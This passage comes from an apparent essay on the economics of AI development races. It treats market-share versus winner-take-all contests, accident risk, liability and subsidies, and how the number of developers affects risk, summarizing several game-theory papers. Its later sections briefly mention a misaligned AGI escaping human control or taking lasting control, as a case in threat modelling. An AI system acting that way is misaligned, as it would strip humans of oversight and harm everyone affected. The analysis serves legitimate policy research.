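Next, suppose that an accident at any developer destroys everyone's revenue. Each developer makes the same choice as before, even though more is at stake. The risk of a rival's accident reduces its expected revenue by the same factor whether or not it takes the precaution, so that factor doesn't affect the choice. An accident now does three times as much harm, but each developer still counts only its own third. The chance of at least one accident is 17.6 percent with r at 1 and 42.1 percent with r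 at 3. If the three developers could decide together, they would take every precaution that didn't shrink the total market, because a customer who moves from one to another is no loss to the group. Adding rivals makes matters worse in this setting, as Gan also finds, because 1 − s grows as shares shrink and each developer counts a smaller part of the harm.

An accident might instead harm only outsiders. Then revenue is simply Vs, every precaution lowers it, and the developers take none.

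| Who loses from an accident | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer that caused it | 6.3% | 16.7% | 30% |
| All developers | 6.3% | 16.7% | 30% |
| Outsiders only | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The entries are the chance of an accident at each developer. The last row is the same under every payoff rule. Even a leader who loses nothing by being careful has no financial reason to be careful if only outsiders would suffer. If customers noticed the danger and left, the developer would bear part of the outside harm as lost revenue. For harm that customers don't notice, the reason to be careful has to come from outside the contest.

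Liability can strengthen the incentive to take precautions. A developer that must pay L for an accident stops adding precautions when kPL equals rVs(1 − s). In a market worth 100, split equally among three developers, a liability of 100 reduces the chance of an accident to 2.2 percent when r is 1 and 6.7 percent when r is 3. A liability of 10 has a small effect when r is 1 and none when r is 3. The payoff rule still matters because tripling r triples the liability needed to reach the same level of risk.

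### When the rival would go ahead anyway

Holding back lowers the total risk in the three-developer example, but not in the race that Tan (2025) studies in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In that race, two players decide when to deploy a dangerous system. The first to deploy takes essentially the whole prize, and a catastrophe hurts both equally.

A simplified version of the argument uses a prize of 100, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a loss of 1,000 to each player if it happens. A player that deploys first expects 80 − 200 = −120, while a player that waits as the rival deploys the same system expects −200, so deploying is better by 80. If the loss is 10,000, the figures are −1,920 and −2,000, and deploying is still better by 80. The expected loss is the same whichever player deploys, so its size doesn't change this comparison, although both players would prefer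 that nobody deployed.

Tan calls the set of conditions in which players deploy at a negative expected value the "suicide region," and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Two remedies eliminate it in his model: making the player that deploys privately liable for at least twice the loss that a catastrophe imposes on each player, and sharing the prize. In the simplified version, splitting the 100 equally regardless of who goes first makes both options worth −160. Players then gain nothing by going first, so waiting would be better if it reduced the risk even slightly.

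Tan's result assumes that the rival will deploy regardless, with the same chance of disaster. If one side's delay gave both sides time to make the system safer, or made the rival more willing to wait, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The result also assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing. Tan defends this assumption for artificial general intelligence (a system that can do all human cognitive tasks), but it doesn't describe today's market for AI models.

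### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the standard winner-take-all benchmark. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level S between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus S, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability S and causes a disaster with probability 1 − S.

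A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival's AI works, where η is the teams' enmity. At η = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at η = 0, a team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. To win, the runner-up must cut its own safety below S − Δ, where S is the leader's safety, and its AI would then work with a probability of at most S − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)S. It has no reason to cut corners as long as S is at most Δ/η, so the leader chooses

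$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

When η is 0.5 and the teams are level, safety is zero. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over the capabilities that they might have.

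| μ | η | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When μ is high, capability matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins, and the risk is lower. Reducing enmity also lowers the risk. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. With two such teams, giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same small amount whatever its true capability, while the greater chance of disaster applies only if it wins, which happens half the time. Teams that know their relative capability give up safety whenever, and only when, doing so benefits them.

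Races are usually more dangerous when teams know both capabilities than when each team knows only its own. When both are known, the danger comes from close races. When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too. If μ is large, two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close in capability. In the last row, where μ and η are both low, private capabilities are more dangerous.

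The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that complete safety is possible, that achieving it lowers everyone's score by the same amount, and that a tiny difference in score decides everything. The 0 percent entries arise because safety can't exceed 1, and they don't imply that real ignorance removes all danger.

Enmity, η, can also be read as the gap between first and second prize, since the loser receives 1 − η. This reading connects the model to market share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses it to study a promise by firms to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. The donations narrow the gap because the loser also benefits from them.

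If the lead is again 0.2 and η is 0.5, and firms value a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar they keep, a pledge to donate half of the winnings lowers the effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.31 and raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.64. A pledge of 71 percent makes the leader completely safe. It also raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.71, because a smaller but certain prize is worth more than a full prize that a disaster would probably destroy. Bova and colleagues recognize that a firm with such winnings might be powerful enough to break its promise.

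### A less decisive race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the payoffs of this model but lets luck affect who wins. Two states compete to develop a dangerous military technology, and the logit formula turns their scores into chances of winning. When the sensitivity γ is very high, the state with the higher score always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

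When the two states are equally capable and know it, the payoffs imply a safety level of 2/(γη) or 1, whichever is smaller. When γ is low, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even equally capable rivals keep some precautions. The next table gives the chance of disaster for several known leads, with η at 0.9.

| Lead in capability | Higher score always wins | Logit formula, γ = 5 |
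|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 15% |

Luck makes close races safer and lopsided races more dangerous, the same pattern as in the price of caution, but lopsided races become more dangerous for a different reason. With a lead of 0.9, the leader's safety is 0.99, almost as high as in the decisive race. But with luck, the leader loses about 21 percent of the time, to a rival whose safety is only 0.35.

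Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all possible leads and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states don't know their rivals' capabilities, the risk always rises with γ, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher at an extremely large γ than at one close to zero. In their simulations, the risk rises sharply, then falls slightly once γ passes about 20.

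Luck also affects whether openness makes the race safer. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues (μ of 1.44 and η of 0.9), public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when γ is above 6, and safer when it is below. If capabilities are public, a state that is far behind sees little point in taking risks, but if they are private, it may cut corners for fear of being behind. When γ is high, however, a small lead decides the race, and two states that discover they are level cut their precautions drastically. The paper also finds that a state that doesn't know its own capability never runs a greater risk than one that does.

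They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the American and British governments believed that more effort would reliably produce a bomb, and spending and secrecy increased. The example fits the theory, but wartime urgency would also explain much of what happened, and the authors acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

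A market for AI differs from this race because several developers release systems at once, and the runner-up's system can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting overall safety depend on both sides' precautions. If each side contributes half and η is 0.9, states that don't know their capabilities choose a safety level only 55 percent as high as when only the winner's precautions count (provided the winner-only level was below the maximum). Each state then bears the full performance loss from its own precautions but controls only half of overall safety.

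### Cheaper compute and subsidies

So far each developer has had a fixed budget. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers instead buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers, the ratio formula with r = 1. If a disaster occurs, no developer gets the prize and each suffers an additional loss. In the base case, any developer can cause a disaster.

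Whether cheaper compute improves safety depends on the payoff rule and on θ, a technical quantity that measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, making compute more expensive for two identical developers improves safety when θ is above 1 and worsens it when θ is below 1. For example, if both developers double their compute for performance and for safety, their odds of avoiding an accident fall by 16 percent when θ is 1.5 and rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5.

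Subsidizing just one developer's compute heavily enough can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the other developer can no longer compete and the subsidized one can afford to spend heavily on safety. But unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely before a larger one makes it less likely. The result also assumes that the prize doesn't grow with performance. If it did, a dominant developer would still want to increase capability.

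Jensen and colleagues also find that if one developer gets twice as much performance from its compute as the other and θ is fairly high, halving the price of compute for the stronger developer is better for safety than halving it for the weaker one. This fits the r(1 − s) rule, since helping the leader increases its share, so it gives up less by being cautious, while helping the laggard makes the race closer. At still higher values of θ, no subsidy is best.

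Subsidizing the developer that cares more about safety works if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the two developers' beliefs are closer, the subsidy can backfire because the rival responds by cutting corners on safety. If caring more about safety means regarding a disaster as worse, it is often better to subsidize the less careful developer. With a lead, that developer feels less pressure to race, and the more careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

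The conclusions come from solving the model numerically for many sets of parameter values, so they are not mathematically proven. Developers in the model also can't enter or leave the market, which matters most for the very large subsidies.

### No region of free caution

In a winner-take-all race, a company with a clear lead could protect outsiders at no expense to its investors if its staff or founders wanted to. Under a share rule, every precaution reduces revenue, so a developer always has an incentive to drop another one. A developer with a 60 percent share that gives up 10 percent of its capability loses 4.3 percent of its revenue when r is 1 and 12.9 percent when r is 3.

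This is a disadvantage of sharing the market, but a leader can use the free region only if it knows how large its lead is and expects to keep it. On Epoch AI's capability index the median lead lasts about seven weeks, so a leader that spent three extra months on testing would usually lose its place. If luck also affects who wins, there is no free region, because a slightly better score always improves the leader's chance of winning.

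A precaution that slightly reduces capability is also worthwhile if it protects enough revenue. When accidents are rare, a developer with a third of the market can give up 1 percent of its capability without lowering its expected revenue if the precaution reduces the chance of losing that revenue by at least 0.67 percentage points (r = 1) or 2 points (r = 3). Preventing many ordinary failures, such as a data breach that would drive away corporate customers, could plausibly justify such a precaution.

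Precautions against rare catastrophes are much harder to justify on this basis. If a precaution eliminates a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, the same developer benefits only if it gives up less than 0.15 percent of its capability when r is 1, or 0.05 percent when r is 3. A precaution that delays a model by weeks would probably require giving up far more than that.

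## How the number of developers changes effort and accident risk

In the experiment where students added up numbers, proportional prizes attracted more contestants than winner-take-all prizes. If sharing the AI market also keeps more developers in it, it affects safety partly through their number. Economists disagree about whether more developers increase or reduce the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two rivals are more dangerous than ten, while *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger grows as firms join. Gan also finds that with more rivals, each laboratory demands a larger reduction in hazard before it accepts a month's delay.

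### Less effort each, more effort in total

In the basic share contest, each developer spends less as more rivals join, but total spending rises. With V = 100 and r = 1, two developers spend 25 each, or 50 in total, while ten spend 9 each, or 90 in total.

With these figures, accident risk can either rise or fall as the number of developers grows. Suppose each unit of effort adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of an accident. If every developer's programme is a separate source of danger, the risk rises from about 5 percent with two developers to about 9 percent with ten. If only the largest programme matters, the risk falls from 2.5 percent to 0.9 percent.

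The calculation also leaves out precautions. A developer that spends less might still take more risks with what it builds.

### When the least cautious developer sets the risk

Polborn begins with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In his model, n players develop versions of the same technology, and each chooses x, how loosely to restrict its own version. Looser versions are more powerful. If any player's x exceeds an unknown threshold, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the probability of catastrophe, P, depends only on the highest x chosen.

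If there is no catastrophe, Tullock's ratio formula converts the players' strengths into chances of winning, with decisiveness r (Polborn's α). Polborn notes that the formula can also give shares of the technology's benefits, so the results apply to share contests too. Loosening restrictions does not directly reduce a player's payoff.

Suppose a catastrophe costs each player 1 and the whole prize is worth v. A player with share $s_i$ then expects

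$$(1-P)\,s_i\,v - P$$

A developer that is stricter than a rival can gain market share by loosening its restrictions to the rival's level. This adds no danger, because the rival's looser restrictions already determine the risk. In any equilibrium with fixed choices, all developers therefore choose the same x.

Nobody wants to be stricter than the rest, so x is an equilibrium as long as nobody wants to be looser. The player with the highest v is the most tempted to loosen, and Polborn proves that this player's preferences alone determine which levels of x are equilibria. If nine developers have a v of 0.01 and the tenth has a v of 0.1, the equilibria are the same as for ten developers with a v of 0.1. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending mankind. In this model, even a developer that nearly shared this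 view would match the rival with the highest v.

The absence of any restrictions is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the risk alone. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, which is the only one left if the players move one after another. If it lies short of the maximum risk, it satisfies

$$\frac{r\,v\,(n-1)}{n(n+v)} = \varepsilon$$

where ε is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when the loosest developer loosens its restrictions by another 1 percent. If survival falls from 60 to 58.8 percent, for example, ε is 2.

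In Polborn's worked example, the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to x, which makes ε equal to P/(1 − P). He sets v at 0.1, so catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. With r at 30, his formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe for two developers, 39 percent for three, 32 percent for five and 21 percent for ten. An r of 30 is extreme, since a developer tied with its only rival could raise its share from 50 to about 57 percent by becoming 1 percent more capable. With r at 3, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent for two developers and 2.6 percent for ten.

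In this model, accident risk is zero with one developer, highest with two, and lower with each further developer. A single developer takes no risk because it gets the whole benefit however strict it is about safety. With two developers, each has the most to gain from a small advantage. A developer that raises its capability by 1 percent gains r(n − 1)/n² percentage points of market share, which is 0.25r with two developers but only 0.09r with ten. It loses almost the same amount in a catastrophe in either case, 1.05 with two developers and 1.01 with ten, because its own death is equally bad for it however many others die.

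The result that two is the worst number of developers requires v to be at most 1. A player with a v of 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss that brings either the prize or catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse such a bet.

If looser development costs money, players may not all match the most reckless one. Polborn says that those who care much less about winning may then choose a lower x than those who care most. When all players do match, the one who cares most still sets the risk, but a high r no longer guarantees that everyone drops all restrictions, because the cost may deter them.

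### What a developer has to lose

Polborn's condition also helps to explain why models in which developers can lose only their revenue reach the opposite conclusion. He does not make this comparison himself, but it takes only a small change to his formula. Let V be the value of the whole market and D the part of a developer's loss from a catastrophe that doesn't depend on its market share. Polborn's v is then V/D, and his condition becomes

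$$\varepsilon = r\,\frac{n-1}{n}\times\frac{V/n}{V/n + D}$$

The first part is r(1 − s) from earlier, applied to equal developers. It is the percentage that 1 percent more capability adds to revenue, and it grows with the number of developers. The second part is revenue as a fraction of everything the developer would lose in a catastrophe. It shrinks as developers join, because each has less revenue while D stays the same.

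If D is zero, the second part equals 1, so recklessness rises with the first part as each new rival enters. If D is much larger than the market, the second part falls faster than the first rises, and recklessness declines from two developers onward. For values of D between these extremes, recklessness rises and then falls, peaking when n is about $1+\sqrt{1+V/D}$.

The table applies the formula to Polborn's example, with r at 3 and a market worth 100. It gives the probability of catastrophe.

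| Developers | D = 0 (revenue only) | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 60.6% | 33.3% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 61.5% | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 73.0% | 57.4% | 19.7% | 2.6% |

D affects accident risk far more than the number of developers does. Going from two developers to ten changes the risk by 13 percentage points when only revenue is at stake, while raising D from zero to 1,000 cuts it by more than 50 points for any number of developers.

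The model in *Racing to Ruin* belongs in the column where D is zero, because a disaster in that model ends the firms' profits and causes them no other loss. Fudenberg and Koh work with two firms but note that their argument for a ceiling on the technology extends to more. With n equal firms, the β + γ/2 in their share-contest example becomes β + γ(n − 1)/n. With γ = 1 and the other values from their chart, the ceiling rises from about 3.5 with two firms to 3.9 with three and 4.5 with ten. This matches the formula with D at zero, which predicts that more firms push the frontier further.

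For an AI company, D depends on who makes the decisions and what they could lose. A company can't lose more than it owns, so managers who act only for its shareholders might treat D as nearly zero. Shareholders who also own stock in many other companies would lose some of that wealth too, so their D is larger. Founders who expect a catastrophe to kill them and their families have a large D, as Polborn's players do. If an accident led governments to close the whole industry, each company would lose its business and not much else, so D would be small whoever decides.

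### Racing with a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides scarce resources, such as compute and skilled staff, between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe ("doom") but delays arrival. In *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), a seminar version of the work, each firm finishes at a random date, and the chance of catastrophe depends on how much the first finisher put into speed relative to safety. If there is a catastrophe, every firm suffers a large loss. Otherwise, the first finisher takes the prize.

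When a fixed pool of industry resources is divided among more firms, each firm has less influence over who wins, which weakens its incentive to race. But a firm's corner-cutting does harm only if that firm wins, and its chance of winning falls as rivals join, so it also has less reason to hold back. The second effect is stronger, so the industry puts more of its resources into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

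A stripped-down version reproduces these results. Suppose that a firm's chance of finishing first is proportional to the resources it puts into speed, and that the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of the winner's resources that went into speed. The prize is worth 100, a catastrophe costs each firm 100, and firms don't mind waiting. In equilibrium,

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{n-1}{n}\times\frac{V}{V+D}$$

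| Firms | Share of resources for speed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 28.6% | 28.6% | −14.3 |
| 10 | 31.0% | 31.0% | −24.1 |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which the expected payoff reaches zero the critical market size. Here it is three, and in general it is 2 + V/D. With more firms than that, every firm would rather nobody built AGI, yet all of them race. A firm that dropped out of a five-firm race would still face all the danger from the other four but lose its chance of the prize, so its expected payoff would fall from −14.3 to −27.3. Dziuda gives this explanation in a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita adds that it may explain why some companies call for regulation while investing billions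 in the race. Rules that bind every company would relieve the pressure on each to race.

The critical market size also determines whether extra resources raise or lower the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that it lowers the danger when there are fewer firms than the critical size and raises it when there are more. The stripped-down version shows the same pattern once impatience is added. With two firms, the chance of catastrophe falls from 23.1 percent when resources are so scarce that waiting for AGI halves its value to 20.0 percent when they are so plentiful that AGI arrives almost at once. With five firms, the same change raises it from 26.5 to 28.6 percent.

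With two firms, AGI has a positive expected value, so impatient firms have a reason to hurry. Extra resources shorten the wait anyway, so the firms gain less by cutting back on safety. With five firms, AGI has a negative expected value, so impatient firms have a reason to delay it. Extra resources make delay harder, which weakens that reason.

Limits on compute can therefore make a race among a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each, so that each can pursue both speed and safety. Such policies improve welfare only in some of the environments that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider. The case for reducing the number of firms also assumes that only the winner's system is dangerous.

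Their work also supports binding promises to go slower. In the two-firm version without impatience, suppose one firm commits to putting 10 percent of its resources into speed instead of 20. The other's best reply is to cut its own share to 15.5 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 20 to 13 percent, and the first firm's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22 although it wins less often. Its rival's payoff rises from 20 to 38, so each firm would prefer the other to make the promise. Gan is less optimistic about restraint by one laboratory, because its rivals' response depends on the structure of the prize and may not reinforce that restraint.

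A cautious public project could have a similar effect. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government-sponsored developer that put safety ahead of speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Because it would add a competitor, its value would depend on whether the government kept it slow. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita point out that competing countries have another motive to race, which is to prevent a rival from winning.

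### Three ways of adding up accident risk

When D is large, developers in Polborn's model become more careful as their number grows. This does not happen in the race for AGI, where every firm also loses a fixed amount in a catastrophe. The results differ because the models combine the risks from several developers differently. In Polborn's model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, the most advanced or least restricted system determines the risk. In the models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's system matters. In Gan's model, every laboratory adds to the risk.

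The table compares these rules using the earlier example, in which each percent of capability a developer gives up removes about a tenth of its remaining accident risk. It shows the chance of at least one accident in the industry when r is 1, the market is worth 100, and an accident costs every developer its revenue plus another 100. For the rule under which the least cautious developer sets the risk, the table uses the safest equilibrium.

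| Developers | Least cautious developer sets the risk | Winner sets the risk | Every developer adds risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 4.3% | 7.8% |

When every developer adds risk, each is as careful as in Polborn's model. With ten developers, each runs half the risk it would with two, but there are five times as many, so the total risk more than doubles. Gan reports a similar pattern for laboratories that each carry a fixed hazard. As more laboratories join, each may put a smaller share of its compute into capability research, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calibrates.

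When only the winner's system counts, a larger D makes developers more careful, however many of them there are. It doesn't reverse the effect of adding rivals, because each added rival still makes every other developer less likely to be the winner, whose recklessness does the harm.

If the developers in the table had only revenue to lose, the risk would rise with their number under all three rules. Polborn's result therefore holds only if D is large and the least cautious developer alone determines the risk.

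His rule suits dangers that depend on a level of capability, such as the ability to escape human control. If one developer has reached that level safely, a second developer reaching it adds little risk. The rule is less convincing when equally capable models can differ in how dangerous they are because their developers trained them on different data or guarded them differently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a related rule for two firms, in which the danger depends on how far the most advanced technology exceeds what safety research can handle. In that model, faster safety progress favours a slower pace, but both firms racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

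The winner's rule fits accidents that only the first system of its kind could cause, or that come from a system whose developer could stop everyone else from building a rival. A misaligned AGI that took lasting control would be an example. The rule fits the current market poorly, since several companies sell comparable models at the same time and any of them could have an accident.

Adding up the risk of all developers is the natural choice for theft of a model, a containment failure during testing, or a release that helps someone make a weapon. Each company has its own security staff and makes its own release decisions, and a thief has more targets when there are ten companies than when there are two.

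Gan separates the danger of having a model in use from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. More developers clearly add to the danger from training if each trains its own frontier models. Their effect on the danger from models in use depends on whether that danger grows with the number of models or with the amount of use. If ten companies serve the same customers that two served before, the number of people trying to misuse a model might not change, but they would have more models to try, including the least protected one.

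Accidents at different companies may also have a common cause. If all developers use the same methods, a flaw in one model is probably present in the others. At the extreme, where ten models all fail together or not at all, the chance of a disaster in the example would be 0.8 percent instead of 7.8 percent. But similarity can also change how developers behave. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a race to deploy a risky system too early becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

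They also find the opposite distortion, in which fewer firms enter than would maximize their joint profit. A firm may hold back its own system so that a rival tries the technology first and reveals whether it is safe. More rivals could strengthen this motive, because a firm can then learn from more experiments that it doesn't have to run itself. Waiting reduces the number of systems in use, but firms learn whether the technology is safe only if one of them deploys it before knowing.

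## When rivals prefer a gamble to a safe improvement

In contest theory, risk-taking means choosing a project with more variable results but the same average. For example, a developer takes a risk if it chooses an even chance of its next model scoring 40 or 60 on capability over a certain score of 50. The risk here is about how capable the model will be, not about accidents.

### Why the shape of the payoff curve matters

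A gamble raises a rival's average payoff if the curve relating capability to payoff gets steeper as capability rises, because gaining ten points then adds more payoff than losing ten points takes away. If the curve flattens, the gamble lowers the average payoff. The slope itself determines how much payoff a rival gives up by taking a precaution.

Suppose two firms share a market by the logit formula with γ at 0.1, and one is ten points behind, which gives it 26.9 percent of the market. If it takes a gamble with equal odds of gaining or losing ten points, it ends up either level with its rival, with 50 percent, or twenty points behind, with 11.9 percent. Its average share is 31.0 percent. A guaranteed gain of two points would give it the same share. The firm would therefore prefer this gamble, which adds no points on average, to a safe project that adds one point.

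The leader has the opposite incentive. Its share is 73.1 percent, and the same gamble would either raise it to 88.1 percent or lower it to 50 percent, an average of 69.0 percent.

In a winner-take-all race that the best model always wins, a laggard gains from any gamble that can put it in first place, even a very bad one. Suppose a firm is ten points behind and can try a project with a 10 percent chance of gaining twenty points and a 90 percent chance of losing fifty. Trying it raises the firm's chance of winning from zero to 10 percent. Under the logit formula, the same project would cut the firm's average share from 26.9 to 7.5 percent. A laggard in a share contest still has revenue to lose, so it turns down gambles that it would accept in a winner-take-all race.

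### Three level rivals

Under the logit formula, the curve gets steeper up to a share of one half and flattens after that, so every developer with less than half the market gains from variance. With two equal firms, a gamble neither helps nor hurts, but with three, each has a third of the market and wants to gamble. The table shows a developer's average share, with γ again at 0.1 and every gamble either gaining or losing ten points.

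| Rivals that gamble | Share if the developer plays safe | Share if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.3% | 36.6% |
| One | 31.7% | 34.7% |
| Both | 30.5% | 33.3% |

Each rival does better by gambling, whatever the others do. When all three gamble, each is back to an average share of a third, so none has gained.

Even a market leader can gain from variance if it holds less than half the market. Of the five flagship models compared on Epoch's index, the highest-scoring one would hold less than half when γ is 0.1 or 0.3, so all five developers would gain from variance. When γ is 1, the leader would hold well over half and would prefer a safe improvement.

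Lower decisiveness makes the gamble less tempting. If γ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, a firm with 26.9 percent of a two-firm market gains 1.1 percentage points from the ten-point gamble instead of 4.1.

### The ratio formula gives a different answer

When r is 1, the ratio formula gives a developer less additional share for each extra point it scores, so nobody gambles on capability. A developer that scores 20 against rivals on 50 and 30 has a 20 percent share. If it takes an even gamble between scoring 10 and 30, its share will be either 11.1 or 27.3 percent. The average is 19.2 percent, the same share it would have if it lost one point for certain.

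For higher values of r, a small gamble pays when the developer's share s satisfies

$$s < \frac{r-1}{2r}$$

The limit is a quarter of the market when r is 2, a third when r is 3, and close to half when r is very large. With r at 2, the developer on 20 has 10.5 percent of the market, and the same gamble raises its average share to 11.9 percent.

These results also hold when the formula gives each developer's chance of winning the whole market rather than its share of it, provided developers care only about their average payoff. A winner-take-all race whose outcome is uncertain enough may therefore encourage less gambling than a shared market whose customers respond sharply to capability.

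Whether the formula seems to reward a gamble also depends on how a developer measures capability. Suppose the untried method is equally likely to halve or double the useful work that the model does. The developer on 20 then ends up with 10 or 40, and its average share rises to 22.2 percent even with r at 1. The gamble raises the average amount of useful work from 20 to 25, but on a scale where each doubling adds the same number of points, it has the same average as playing safe. The ratio formula becomes a logit on that second scale, which is why it seems to reward variance.

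To show that a market encourages gambling, we need to know how customers respond to capability and how the results of training runs are distributed on the same scale. Without an estimate of customers' response, we can't say how strong the incentive to gamble is for today's developers.

### Risk-taking in tournaments

The proportion of contestants who win also matters. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) analyzes contests in which this proportion is fixed and performance follows a normal distribution. A contestant does better with more variable performance if fewer than half win, and with less variable performance if more than half win. Each is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others choose.

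In a simplified example, a developer can score 50 for certain or take an even chance of 20 or 80, and each of its two rivals is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. If a customer will buy only the best model, the developer makes the sale 25 percent of the time with the certain 50 and 34 percent of the time with the gamble. If the customer will buy the best two, it makes the sale 75 percent of the time with the certain 50 and 66 percent of the time with the gamble. A company that approves two of three suppliers may therefore discourage gambling as well as give the runner-up some income.

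Gaba and colleagues find a similar pattern for imitation. Contestants should make their results less correlated with each other's when few of them win, and more correlated when many do. In AI, a market with few winners might lead developers to use different methods. Each result would then be less predictable, but every model having the same flaw could also become less likely.

*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) finds that a contestant in a weak position should maximize variability and one in a strong position should minimize it. A weak position can come from low ability, a handicap or poor results in earlier rounds.

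Two models extend this idea to races that continue over time. In *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003), firms repeatedly choose between a technology with steady progress and one with erratic progress. The paper gives conditions under which the leader chooses the steady technology and the laggard the erratic one, like a losing sports team with nothing to lose. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004) models two players who choose variance continuously while earning an income that depends on how far ahead they are. Patient players play it safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

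Income in Anderson and Cabral's model has an upper and a lower limit, as market share does, and this is the condition that matters most for AI. It means that a firm far behind has little to lose by gambling, while a firm far ahead has little to gain. If a lead kept enlarging the market without limit, the leader might want to gamble as well. Even with bounded income, Anderson and Cabral identify a condition under which both players choose the risky strategy.

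### Gambling instead of working

So far effort has been fixed. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, lets contestants in Lazear and Rosen's tournament choose both how hard they work and how variable their results are. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and put in little effort.

The earlier tournament with prizes of 80 and 20 shows why a contestant might prefer to gamble. When the standard deviation of luck is 20, each contestant's effort is 42.3 and costs 17.9, which leaves an average payoff of 32.1. If one contestant instead makes no effort and picks a project with a standard deviation of 200, it still wins about 42 percent of the time because its results vary so much, and its average payoff rises to 45. Effort therefore falls sharply when extreme gambles are available at no cost.

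Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, which makes low risk and high effort an equilibrium. An employer could perhaps do this, but customers have no reason to pay the most for a middling AI model.

Gambling doesn't always lower effort, however. When Kim and colleagues let contestants choose the distribution of luck as well as their effort, they find that a winner-take-all prize draws the most expected effort for a wide variety of cost functions. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) shows that letting contestants gamble can raise both effort and earnings. When effort alone decides the ranking, contestants randomize their effort, which is wasteful if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A gamble can avoid this waste by making results unpredictable while effort stays steady. In the earlier contest among three rivals for a prize of 100,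 random effort costs 33.3 on average, while a steady effort with the same average would cost 25.

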